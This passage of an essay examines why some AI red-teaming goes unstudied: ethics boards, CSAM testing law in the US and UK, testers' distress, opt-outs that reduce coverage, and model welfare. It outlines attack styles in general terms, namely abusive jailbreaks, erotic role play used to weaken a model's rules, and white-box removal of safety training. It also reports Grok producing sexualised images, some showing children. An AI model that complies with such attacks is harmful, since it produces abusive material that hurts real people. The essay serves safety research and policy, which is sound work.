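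Boards may also discourage work that they never see. A researcher who expects months of paperwork might test scams on a model and leave out the human victims, or use an attacker model instead of hiring people. But automated attacks are also cheaper and faster, so their popularity doesn't show that researchers are avoiding review. Sri Ramulu and colleagues acknowledge that studies researchers decided against for ethical reasons don't appear in published papers. Those studies wouldn't appear in a board's files either if the researchers never applied.

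In nine of the 116 security papers from 2024 that involved human subjects, the researchers reported that they had wanted an ethics board's approval but had no board to ask.

### Why boards ask for safeguards

Boards have good reason to be careful with experiments on people, because volunteers may be deceived or upset while most of the benefit goes to others. Gressel and colleagues recorded no cases of serious distress, but after they revealed which partner was the AI, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Another had found the conversations "almost addictive".

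Red teaming can be unpleasant for the people who do it, even when nobody deceives them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) paid 20 South Korean graduates of less prestigious universities $38 each to get a chatbot to produce prejudiced statements about such graduates. Some participants came away stressed or with a lower opinion of their own group, though taking part also gave people a sense of purpose.

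A board approved this study too, with safeguards. The researchers warned applicants about offensive content and turned away seven who showed possible symptoms of trauma. This may have made the results look milder than they would be for the people most affected by the stereotype. But 117 people applied for 20 places, so the screening did not prevent the study.

It is harder to decide how much discomfort a board should accept. The Common Rule defines minimal risk by the harm or discomfort that people ordinarily encounter in daily life. A fake email sent for a study easily meets that standard, since most people with an email account already get fraudulent ones. A week of friendship with a machine that denies being a machine is further from ordinary life, and a reasonable board could have refused it.

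Bhalerao and colleagues, who have interviewed sex workers and other people at risk, caution that discomfort is not the same as distress, and that talking about painful experiences can help if the researcher listens well. *The Menlo Report* warns against ignoring risk, but also against trying to eliminate it, which can deter useful research. Neither argument gives a board a reason to stop a researcher who is alone in an office from shouting at a chatbot.

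## Sexual material and the criminal law

Criminal law can stop research that no ethics board oversees. A researcher who asks an image generator for sexual pictures of a child may be committing a crime, even if the purpose is to check that the generator refuses.

The law treats three kinds of sexual material differently. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which American statutes still call child pornography, is illegal in most countries. Sexual images of real adults made without their consent are often illegal to publish and sometimes illegal to create. Sexual text about adults is generally lawful. Someone who complains that researchers avoid "sexual content" could mean any of these, and the likely reason for avoiding each is different.

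### Why a test can be a crime in the United States

No federal law protects companies or researchers who test whether a model can produce CSAM, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, explains in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026) that typing the prompt is technically a request to produce illegal material. If the model complies, the tester then possesses that material, which is evidence against them.

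The exact position depends on the picture:

| Image | Position under US federal law |
|---|---|
| A real, identifiable child, altered by computer | A crime for about 30 years; appeals courts have mostly found no free-speech protection |
| An invented child, in an obscene image | A crime under an obscenity statute, section 1466A |
| An invented child, in an image that is not obscene | Protected speech |

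The protection in the last row comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a 2002 Supreme Court case. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that Section 1466A survives that ruling because it covers only obscene material. Pfefferkorn has seen the Justice Department use an obscenity law in at least half a dozen cases over AI images of children who don't exist.

The protected category is little help to a tester, who can't know in advance which kind of image a prompt will produce. A court also decides whether an image is obscene, long after the test. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, expected online platforms to report all such images, lawful or not, so a commercial service might report a tester for a lawful image.

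Some states have tried to help. Arkansas, for example, exempts adversarial testing from its own law on possessing CSAM. But neither a state exemption nor an AI company's promise not to sue can protect testers from federal prosecution.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers and researchers who provide a model can also face legal risk when users make CSAM with it. Someone who releases an image model could therefore face legal risk both for testing it and for leaving it unsafe.

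### What the Stanford researchers found

In July 2025, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford reported that legal risk was hindering tests for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. Employees were afraid of going to prison for doing their jobs, and the companies feared both prosecution and bad publicity.

This is evidence of what people fear, which may differ from what prosecutors would do. Companies also have a reason to blame the law, since that sounds better than saying the tests were expensive or embarrassing. Thorn's account is more convincing because it is a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, so distaste is very unlikely to keep it from studying the subject. Its engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but holds back because "there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky".

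Low demand for such images is not a good explanation. The Stanford team found that platform staff believed AI-generated CSAM was still uncommon on their services. But the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

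Some of the apparent neglect may be secrecy. In 2024, companies including Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai committed to Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Few companies describe what they do, possibly because they fear legal consequences. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mithani that in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation, but the company had not explained its methods.

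### Testing without making the image

Testers have three main substitutes for a direct test.

The first is to check the component concepts separately. Thorn reasons that if a model can depict a child and can depict a nude adult, it can combine the two. Each check is lawful by itself, but the method tests only what a model could do in principle. If a company has added filters to block the combination, checking the components can't show whether a determined user could get past them.

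The second is to filter the training data so that the model never learns one of the components. This may not work either. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, described an experiment in which an international team removed about 94% of the training data for a concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses. These results were preliminary, and some of the data remained, so they don't show that complete removal would fail. But complete removal is hard with millions of images and imperfect detection software.

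Testers can also work with an authorised body. Mithani reports that in the United States, only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has federal authorisation to handle CSAM. Thorn's engineers send their work to partners who are allowed to store and review the material, then wait for feedback. This is slower than normal testing, in which an engineer can change a model and test it again straight away.

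*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, a 2026 paper by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues from Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, lists 15 open research problems in this area. Their proposals include auditing models without producing images, for instance by examining a model's internal workings for signs that it can combine dangerous concepts, a use of the technique they describe as unexplored. They also point out that no public benchmark exists for judging filters against CSAM, and that the prompts red teamers invent may not resemble those offenders use. Even a researcher with no aversion to the subject would therefore have trouble finding suitable data.

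### Grok and the case for a safe harbour

In late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Reuters counted 102 such attempts in ten minutes. According to Hendrix, Grok complied with about one in five, or roughly 20, though a ten-minute count can't give a reliable total for the day or the week.

Some of the images showed children. After one incident on 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for "a failure in safeguards". The chatbot had written it in response to a user's prompt, so it wasn't an official statement from xAI, the company that makes Grok. xAI answered Reuters' request for comment with the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

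Governments reacted quickly. By 4 January 2026, French ministers had reported the content to prosecutors, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had said that such abuse could lead to prosecution. Indian officials had ordered X to fix the problem and threatened legal action. The European Commission had recently fined X €120 million for other violations.

In a New York Times essay that Newser summarised on 12 January, Pfefferkorn used the scandal to urge Congress to hold hearings and create a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers who responsibly test models for CSAM. Pfefferkorn argued that companies can't close a loophole until they find it, and that finding it may mean producing the illegal image, while criminals experiment without this restriction.

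Pfefferkorn compares this with computer security, where researchers could once face prosecution for finding flaws. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The policy came only after major attacks by Russian hackers, and Pfefferkorn doesn't want Congress to wait as long this time.

### Permission or will

Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change, but doubts that xAI has much interest in making Grok safer. The evidence partly supports this doubt. Months before the scandal, Business Insider spoke to about a dozen people who had trained xAI's chatbot and seen many user requests for AI-generated CSAM. The company therefore had good reason to expect trouble without running an illegal test.

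The requests to undress adults are an even weaker argument for a safe harbour. xAI could have tested these requests with photographs of consenting employees without breaking any CSAM law. Users made the requests in plain language, so a basic check would probably have exposed the problem.

Thorn's testimony is better evidence for Pfefferkorn's case than Grok's failures, because Thorn wants to test and says that legal uncertainty prevents it. A safe harbour would help organisations like Thorn but would do little about companies that don't want to test. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, has called for mandatory testing, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). That would deal with unwilling companies, but it would need a safe harbour too, because companies would otherwise have to break the criminal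 law to comply.

Offenders could exploit a safe harbour by posing as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make abuse harder, but it would presumably exclude independent academics, who are the most likely to publish what they find.

### What Congress has done

Pfefferkorn prefers a short, narrow federal law. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute testers, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be slow to arrange and would leave everyone else unprotected.

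Several measures in Congress come close to the subject without protecting people who test a finished model:

- The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025. It targets people who publish sexual images without consent, or threaten to, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's report. The removal duty was due to take effect in May 2026. As of 3 August 2026, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list.
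- The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) announced in July 2025, would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data.
- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would limit the liability of approved companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. It passed from one chamber to the other on 21 May 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025).

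The last bill would protect companies that handle illegal material for a legitimate purpose, and Congress could write a similar protection for model testers. In Pfefferkorn's experience, the obstacle is partly political, because some people in Washington see a safe harbour as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment.

### Britain's testing defence

British law is stricter than American law in that it has no protected category for sexual images of invented children. But Britain has gone further than the United States towards letting people test AI models.

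On 12 November 2025 the government proposed a defence covering CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual sexual images (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). An earlier version of the bill had allowed tests only of tools for generating child abuse images. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they want to test models for any of these three kinds of material. A minister told the House of Lords much the same on 27 November (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

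The bill became law in spring 2026 as the Crime and Policing Act. Section 111, on technology testing, came into force on 29 June. The section covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, and investigations of whether someone has built or adapted the technology for that purpose. The offences it can cover include possessing written advice on abusing children, so the section could apply to chatbots as well as image generators.

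Section 111 doesn't protect anyone by itself, however. It gives ministers a power to create the defence, which takes two further steps:

1. Ministers must make regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.
2. A minister must then authorise the particular tester.

The regulations may set conditions and fees for an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by no more than a fine. Until both steps are complete, section 111 gives no new protection to a university researcher who runs such a test.

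Few organisations are likely to qualify. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), refers to "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. AISI planned to help the Home Office design conditions to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation as a possible tester. AISI listed academics among the experts to consult, but neither document gives a university as an example of a tester. The defence may therefore lead to safer models without producing much published research.

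The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence targets offenders who adapt models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. The official text of *Child sexual abuse image-generators* still marked the offence as "prospective" in July 2026, meaning it was not yet in force. Once it is, researchers who want to study one of these models will need authorisation or another defence just to possess it.

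### Sexual images of adults

A tester working with images of adults can usually remove the main legal problem by getting consent. A company that wants to know whether its model will undress people can test it on photographs of volunteers and publish nothing. In the United States this should carry little risk under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns publication. Britain also makes it a crime to create an intimate image of an adult, or ask for one, without that person's consent, so using volunteers should avoid that problem too.

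Volunteers are not a perfect substitute. A generator might refuse to undress a famous actor because it recognises the face, but comply for a stranger. Testers are unlikely to get an actor's permission to check this. Companies may also be wary of keeping nude pictures of their own staff, even with consent.

Still, the law explains less here than it does for CSAM, and company policy probably explains more. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that explicit material is a major use of generative AI, so companies want to permit some of it while blocking what is illegal. Grok, for example, offered a "Spicy Mode". A company that sells sexual images has a commercial reason to avoid strict safeguards, and perhaps to avoid tests that would show the need for them. That motive doesn't explain why outside researchers would neglect the subject, since they don't profit from the images.

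### Nudify tools

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. According to Pfefferkorn, most are simple products built around an openly available image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5. Jailbreaking such an app has little point because it has few safeguards. Researchers have to ask other questions, such as whether app stores and hosting sites can recognise these tools or whether people can protect their photographs from them.

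Kale and colleagues review the available methods and find weaknesses in each. A digital fingerprint of a known model detects exact copies but misses slightly altered ones. Invisible changes to a photograph can confuse editing software, but enlarging the picture may make those changes ineffective.

Research on the victims is further along, though nobody knows how common the problem is. The Stanford team found that schools were generally not discussing nudify apps with pupils, and that some had handled incidents badly. Victims described missing school, giving up activities and fearing that the pictures would follow them for life. Pfefferkorn's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that American cases are spread across the country but very few relative to its 54 million schoolchildren. In Britain, hundreds of under-18s who reported nude or sexual images of themselves said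 the images were faked or manipulated, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*.

Court cases may reveal more about the businesses involved. NAAG's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* describes a lawsuit that a 16-year-old filed in New Jersey in late 2025 against the developer of the ClothOff app and ten similar services. Her claims are unproven, but a trial could force the developer to disclose records that researchers can't get.

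Building a nudify tool to study it has become legally riskier in Britain. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply one, with a maximum sentence of three years. The testing defence doesn't apply, but there are others, including one for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime and one for people who took all reasonable steps to stop the tool being used without consent. A university researcher might qualify for either but would have to prove it in court.

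### Sextortion

Sextortion commonly means threatening to share a sexual picture, real or AI-generated, unless the victim complies, according to a North Dakota Legislature memo on chatbots. The British government says offenders already use AI images to blackmail children. Neither source tests how readily a chatbot would help commit the crime.

Kale and colleagues come closest to explaining why such tests are scarce. They believe that criminals have not yet adopted AI agents for child sexual exploitation, but warn that an agent able to build relationships could be used for extortion. They call developing extortion prompts "ethically ambiguous" and raise concerns about the legality of the data and the wellbeing of researchers. They add that companies may want strong evidence of misuse before prioritizing the subject. Companies may therefore be waiting for evidence that researchers have difficulty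 collecting.

That passage is some of the clearest support so far for the idea that ethical discomfort limits research, although it also mentions legal and practical obstacles. But it concerns child safety. A researcher could ask a chatbot for a blackmail message to an invented adult without producing any image or involving any child, so the laws on sexual images would not apply. The experiments on phishing and romance scams show that some researchers will study this kind of manipulation and that ethics boards will let them. If studies of adult sextortion are scarce, the reason is more likely to be low priority or discomfort than criminal law.

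### Lawful adult text

Law is the weakest explanation for any shortage of research on text depicting sex between consenting fictional adults. Companies increasingly permit such text. OpenAI announced plans to offer erotic chat, and The Atlantic reported that xAI's instructions to Grok placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content, even with dark or violent themes. Red teams have less reason to request stories that a company allows, because a model that writes them has not failed a test.

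Researchers have reason to test whether sexual role play weakens a model's other rules. For example, a user could role-play an erotic story with a chatbot for an hour and then ask it for a scam script. The four taxonomies compared earlier have no separate class for this attack style, and laws on images would not prevent researchers from studying it.

Company policy might discourage researchers from testing sexual material, if their accounts could be suspended for sexual messages. Embarrassment might too. A doctoral student, for example, may not want to explain the transcripts to a supervisor or have them come up in a job interview. Any such embarrassment isn't universal, since MLCommons put sexual content in a public benchmark. But its prompts are single messages written to a standard, and an hour-long improvised erotic conversation would be much harder to discuss at a lab meeting.

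## Testers' distress and reluctance

A tester may also give up an attack because it is upsetting to carry out. In April 2026, Jamie Bartlett reported in the Guardian that Valen Tagliabue had jailbroken a model by being cruel and abusive to it. Tagliabue wept the next day and sought help.

Bullying a chatbot can evidently hurt the person doing it. But Tagliabue's case isn't an example of a blind spot, because he carried out the attack and it worked. He may also be more sensitive than most testers, since he studies whether language models have welfare, meaning whether things can go well or badly for them. Distress leaves a gap in research only if it stops someone from testing. People might never apply to be testers, decline certain topics, end a conversation before the attack can work, or refuse to repeat an attack.

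### What red teamers report

Researchers have studied testers' distress more than the gaps it might leave in testing. The main data come from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024). In mid-2023, the team surveyed 67 people whose jobs involved harmful content and interviewed 22. Most were content moderators, who decide what may stay on a website, or data labellers, who sort material used to train AI. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming.

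Some of the workers described moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. One red teamer had to read white supremacist blogs, learn the language used there, and bring it back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting harmful output from a model, the worse they could feel about themselves. If this is common, the most skilled red teamers have the most reason to quit.

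The survey's other findings were milder. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who spent more hours on harmful content tended to sleep worse. But red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week on it, while most respondents spent 30 to 40. In later workshops, Zhang and colleagues showed 14 workers a list of 11 problems, and moral injury was among the three that drew the weakest agreement. Only one of the workers identified as an AI tester, so the workshops are weak evidence about red teamers.

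The survey included only people still doing the work, so it would exclude anyone who had found it unbearable and left, or who had read the job description and never applied. One interviewee wanted recruits to be honest about how willing they were to discuss sexual content, profanity, religion and politics. Such screening could improve coverage by finding people who don't mind typing threats. But another worker warned that becoming hardened to harmful content can impair judgement, so the least squeamish testers might also overlook things.

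Some red teamers worked from a prepared list of prompts. One of them liked being able to think "okay, I didn't come up with this". This seems humane, and it makes a tester's own reluctance matter less, but it also gives more influence to whoever writes the list. If that person would rather not write threats, the team won't send any, even though nobody has opted out.

### Writing abuse and reading it

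Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red teaming carries risks that content moderation doesn't. Moderators look at abuse that someone else produced, while red teamers may have to play the abuser, think of what an abuser would say, and keep going until the model produces harmful output. The paper calls this work "interactional labor".

The paper presents no new data from red teamers and relies on research into other occupations. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These comparisons support the idea that doing harm affects people differently from watching it, but they involve real harm, whereas a tester who insults a chatbot knows that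 no person is reading the insults.

In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still measurable, when the woman communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that typing cruel messages to a chatbot is stressful in itself. But the participants were following a set procedure, whereas a red teamer has to invent the cruelty, which might feel worse. Stress during a session also doesn't necessarily cause lasting harm or make someone refuse the next one.

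Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that crowdworkers who attacked a model for an early Anthropic study felt positively about the task.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) is an essay by four people at Microsoft Research, who say it doesn't rest on a particular empirical study or on inside information from Microsoft. They write that a red teamer may have to take on the role of a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan for that character, and then judge the results. They quote one red teamer's proposed motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

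These publications provide less independent support than they seem to. Both Pendse and colleagues and Gillespie and colleagues rely heavily on the AURA study for their claims about red teamers, and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three. AURA recruited some of its interviewees from its survey, so adding the two groups to get 16 red teamers could count some people twice. Gillespie and colleagues say that little empirical research exists on how red teaming affects people.

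### Where the comparison with moderators fails

Content moderation has a longer record than red teaming of research, lawsuits and documented cases of post-traumatic stress disorder, so it can suggest which harms to watch for in red teamers. Both jobs can involve insecure contracts, nondisclosure agreements and repeated exposure to the same awful subjects.

But some differences make red teaming look easier. A red teamer who reads about an invented assault knows that it happened to no one, unlike a moderator who watches a video of a real one, although an image can still be hard to forget. The red teamers in AURA also worked with harmful content for a median of 1.5 hours at a stretch, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole group. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because red teaming was not yet an established full-time job, so the figure could have risen since.

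Protective measures from content moderation don't transfer well to red teaming either. The tools that workers in AURA found most useful included speed controls for video and audio, and moderators can also blur images or turn them grey. These tools change how someone sees or hears existing material, so they don't help a tester who has just spent an hour writing insults.

Methods that actors use after playing disturbing parts may suit red teaming. Some actors "de-role" by doing something that separates them from the character, and they talk about the experience with colleagues. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers could use a separate computer profile or chat application for attacks and hold similar discussions afterwards. Nobody appears to have tested whether these practices reduce red teamers' distress or make them willing to continue.

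The number of people who ask for help is a poor measure of how many need it. All the respondents in AURA had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers used it. One interviewee didn't feel affected enough to join, and another said that wellbeing sessions were "not for vendors", meaning workers supplied by outside firms. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who call a red-teaming event safe because nobody visited the therapists on call. People may stay away because of stigma, lack of time or fear for their jobs.

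### Opting out, rotation and choice of topic

Organisers can reduce distress by letting testers avoid some of the work. An opt-out lets a tester decline a subject or stop partway through. Rotation moves testers between subjects so that nobody spends every week on the same one. Some organisers instead let testers choose their subjects from the start. Gillespie and colleagues list opt-outs and choice of topic among the protections organisers could offer, along with warnings, breaks and checks on mood. Pendse and colleagues take the idea of a varied workload from social work, where it is meant to keep people from feeling that they have little effect.

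Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, while volunteers and crowdworkers get only the protections that organisers choose to provide. Even with a formal opt-out, contractors may not feel free to use it if they suspect that doing so will end their contract.

An invented example shows how opt-outs can affect coverage. Ten testers each have 20 one-hour sessions. The organiser divides these equally among flattery, deception, threats and sustained humiliation, so each attack style should get 50 sessions. Six testers opt out of humiliation and do extra flattery instead. Two of the other four find humiliation so unpleasant that they always stop after half an hour.

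Suppose that humiliation works in 5% of full sessions, independently of the results of other sessions, and never in less than an hour. The chance of finding the fault in n full sessions is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Situation | Full sessions of humiliation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 | 92% |
| Six testers opt out | 20 | 64% |
| Two more stop early | 10 | 40% |

The team had a 60% chance of missing the model's weakness to humiliation. Yet the organiser could truthfully report that ten testers had held 200 sessions covering four attack styles, and if humiliation never worked in those sessions, a reader might conclude that the model resists it.

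The opt-outs do no lasting damage if the organiser notices the gap. For each attack style, the organiser needs to record how many sessions the team planned, started and finished, but not who opted out or why, since recording that might discourage people from opting out. The figures would show a shortfall of 40 full sessions. Eight more willing testers could fill it by doing five each. The two who already finish their sessions could also fill it, but each would have to do 25 sessions of humiliation instead of five, which rotation is meant to prevent. If the organiser can't find more people, the report can at least state that the team completed ten full sessions of humiliation.

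Abolishing opt-outs could make matters worse. A tester who has no choice may type a few half-hearted insults and move on. The organiser would count this as a full session, so the records would no longer show the gap in testing.

The people who opt out may be those whose knowledge the team needs most. One red teamer in AURA wanted a diverse team, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself can have a long-term effect. A survivor of sextortion might recognise a dangerous message that others would consider harmless, but also have good reason not to read it. Such a person could help choose what to test without running the tests.

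### Whether it is wrong to be cruel to a model

Some testers worry about the model as well as themselves. In *why white box redteaming makes me feel weird*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Zygi Straznickas (2025) described experiments that used access to models' internal workings to defeat their safety training. Some outputs included words such as "stop" and "please". On another occasion, a programming mistake led a model to produce what looked like expressions of distress.

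A friend argued that these small models were almost certainly too simple to be conscious. Straznickas mostly accepted this but was less sure about larger models, and found it unpleasant to be "responsible for making models scream" whether or not they were conscious. The post compares this to being a graduate student who hurts mice to study pain. Straznickas kept doing the research by focusing on its benefits and relying on friends. Like Tagliabue's case, this is evidence that a tester felt discomfort, but not that any attack went untried.

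Several people who replied thought nothing had been harmed. One pointed out that the outputs also contained meaningless repetitions of the word "some", which readers ignored because they didn't sound like pleading. Another suggested that the model was imitating stories about mind control from its training data. A third imagined a robot vacuum cleaner programmed to cry out whenever it detected a wall, which few people would think was suffering, however convincing the cry.

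These arguments show that a cry for help isn't enough to establish pain, but not that pain is absent. Another reply was that animals with far smaller brains than ours can suffer, so a model's small size doesn't rule out suffering.

Models' expressions of joy are no stronger evidence of what they feel than their pleas to stop. Kyle Fish, Anthropic's first AI welfare researcher, told Luisa Rodriguez about experiments in which two models could discuss anything they liked. They began by discussing their own consciousness and usually ended in what looked like meditative bliss.

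In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour. They observed which topics the models chose and how they moved through a virtual environment, sometimes with costs or rewards attached. The models' behaviour reliably matched their stated preferences to some degree, which is better evidence of stable preferences than a single dramatic message. But a system could have stable preferences without feeling anything, and Tagliabue and Dung are uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

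Others who study the question are no more confident. In *Are AIs People?*, an interviewer asked Robert Long and Finlinson for the odds that current models matter morally for their own sake, and each tried to get the other to answer first. According to Rodriguez, Long, who founded the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI, thinks people who are too dismissive may exploit beings that can suffer, but that people who are too sympathetic may give AI systems freedoms that make the systems harder to control.

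In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in its chat app, as a last resort, when a user was persistently abusive. The company said it was highly uncertain about Claude's moral status and presented the feature as a precaution with little downside. The feature is probably a weak defence against jailbreaks, because users can start a new conversation or edit an earlier message and continue. But it could make sustained abuse more awkward to study in the app, because the model may end a conversation before the tester finds out whether it would eventually have complied.

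One argument against cruelty to models doesn't depend on whether they feel anything. A commenter on Straznickas's post used the term "moral illusion" for the pity people feel for a cartoon dog or a lamp in the rain, when the only unhappiness is their own. The commenter added that empathy is important in keeping people from being cruel to one another. A tester who learns to ignore a chatbot's pleas might therefore become a little worse at responding to pleas from people. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about cruelty to animals.

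There is little evidence for this effect in red teaming. In Zhang and colleagues' AURA study, one survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion, and an interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive, but the study didn't follow people over time. Testers also have a different purpose from people who bully a chatbot for fun. An actor who plays a murderer every night doesn't usually become violent, although Pendse and colleagues cite actors who had trouble leaving a character behind. Tagliabue's tears suggest that abusing the model had not dulled his empathy.

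If models might be able to suffer, it would be sensible to limit cruel tests without banning them. One successful attack is enough to show that a fault exists, so a team that only wants to fix the fault can stop there. A team that wants to measure how often the attack works needs many more sessions. Using another model to run the attacks would spare the human tester, but could expose the target model to thousands of abusive conversations instead of ten.

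Another reader suggested telling the model afterwards that it had been an experiment and thanking it, much as researchers do with human volunteers. Someone replied that an apology could add to the suffering, because each new message might make the model go through the whole conversation again. Nobody knows which of them is right.

### Self-censorship in other sciences

Testers who skip an attack rarely leave a record, but researchers in other fields have asked scientists what they avoid. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) interviewed 41 academics at prestigious American departments for *Forbidden Knowledge*, a study of knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. According to Bioethics Today's *What Scientists Will Not Touch?*, the interviewees came from seven fields, including computer science, and 42% said their work had been the target of public censure. CBS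 News reported that half felt constrained by formal limits, and even more by unspoken rules about what they could study and how.

If red teaming is like the seven fields covered by the interviews, looking only at laws and ethics boards would miss much of what restrains people. But only a handful of the 41 interviewees were computer scientists, and they spoke years before anyone was jailbreaking chatbots.

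In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) studied what scientists did after a political attack. In 2003, critics in Congress challenged grants from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Most of the grants funded studies of sexual behaviour or drug use. A list of more than 150 researchers circulated, but none of them lost their funding.

Kempner later interviewed 30 of the researchers and got survey answers from 82, about half of those involved. Of the 82:

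- 51% had removed words such as "gay" or "sex workers" from later grant applications.
- 24% had gone further, and most of these (17% of the total) had dropped studies or decided not to renew them.
- 10% felt pride when they learned that they were on the list.

Four had changed their careers, including one who left academic research altogether.

The 17% is the most relevant figure because it represents studies that didn't happen. It amounts to about 14 people, all of whom had faced a public attack on their work. Most red teamers haven't, so we shouldn't expect the same rate among them. The figure is also self-reported, and a researcher might blame politics for dropping a project that had other problems.

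Removing words, by contrast, hides research that still takes place. One researcher explained the tactic as "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." A search for the original term would have missed this work. If red teamers do the same, a study of bullying might appear under a title about "multi-turn persuasion". Someone searching for threats or humiliation would then overestimate how neglected these subjects are.

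People can also hold back out of concern for others. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as action to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than poor quality. They argue that scientists often do this to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups. For example, a supervisor might warn a student out of kindness that transcripts of sexual role play could ruin a job application, and this would stop the study just as surely as if the supervisor had found it disgusting.

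*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how common such worries are. The researchers invited 4,603 psychology professors to respond to ten taboo conclusions, including that sexually coercive behaviour probably evolved because it gave some men an advantage. About 10% took part. Almost all respondents worried about social penalties for stating their beliefs, and tenured professors were as worried as untenured ones. The professors who were surest that a taboo conclusion was true reported the most self-censorship.

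This transfers only partly to red teaming. The professors feared stating a conclusion, whereas a red teamer's problem is more likely to be the method. The finding that threats work on a chatbot offends nobody in particular, and publishing it might bring a researcher welcome attention. Clark, Jussim and colleagues also report that censorship is less common in science and engineering than in the social sciences and humanities. The comparison is closer for sexual subjects, which alarmed politicians in Kempner's study and could embarrass a computer scientist too.

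It is hard to prove that distaste caused a particular decision, because people can nearly always give a respectable reason for it. Clark, Jussim and colleagues describe an experiment that avoided this problem. Researchers sent ethics boards proposals that were identical except for the group whose treatment they would examine. The boards were more likely to reject studies of discrimination against white men than studies of discrimination against women or minorities. They gave reasons such as small samples, but didn't apply them equally.

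The same method could work for red teaming. Researchers could send laboratory heads two versions of a proposal with the same cost, sample and harmful requests. In one, testers would flatter a chatbot for an hour, and in the other they would humiliate it for an hour. If the heads rejected the second version more often and gave the sample size as their reason, that would be far better evidence of aversion than anything in the studies of testers' wellbeing.

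## How publication and automation choose which attacks are studied

A laboratory head may turn down a study of humiliation because they doubt anyone would publish the results, not because they object to the subject. Academic careers depend on publication, and an hour of insults typed by hand is hard to turn into a paper.

### From an idea to a paper

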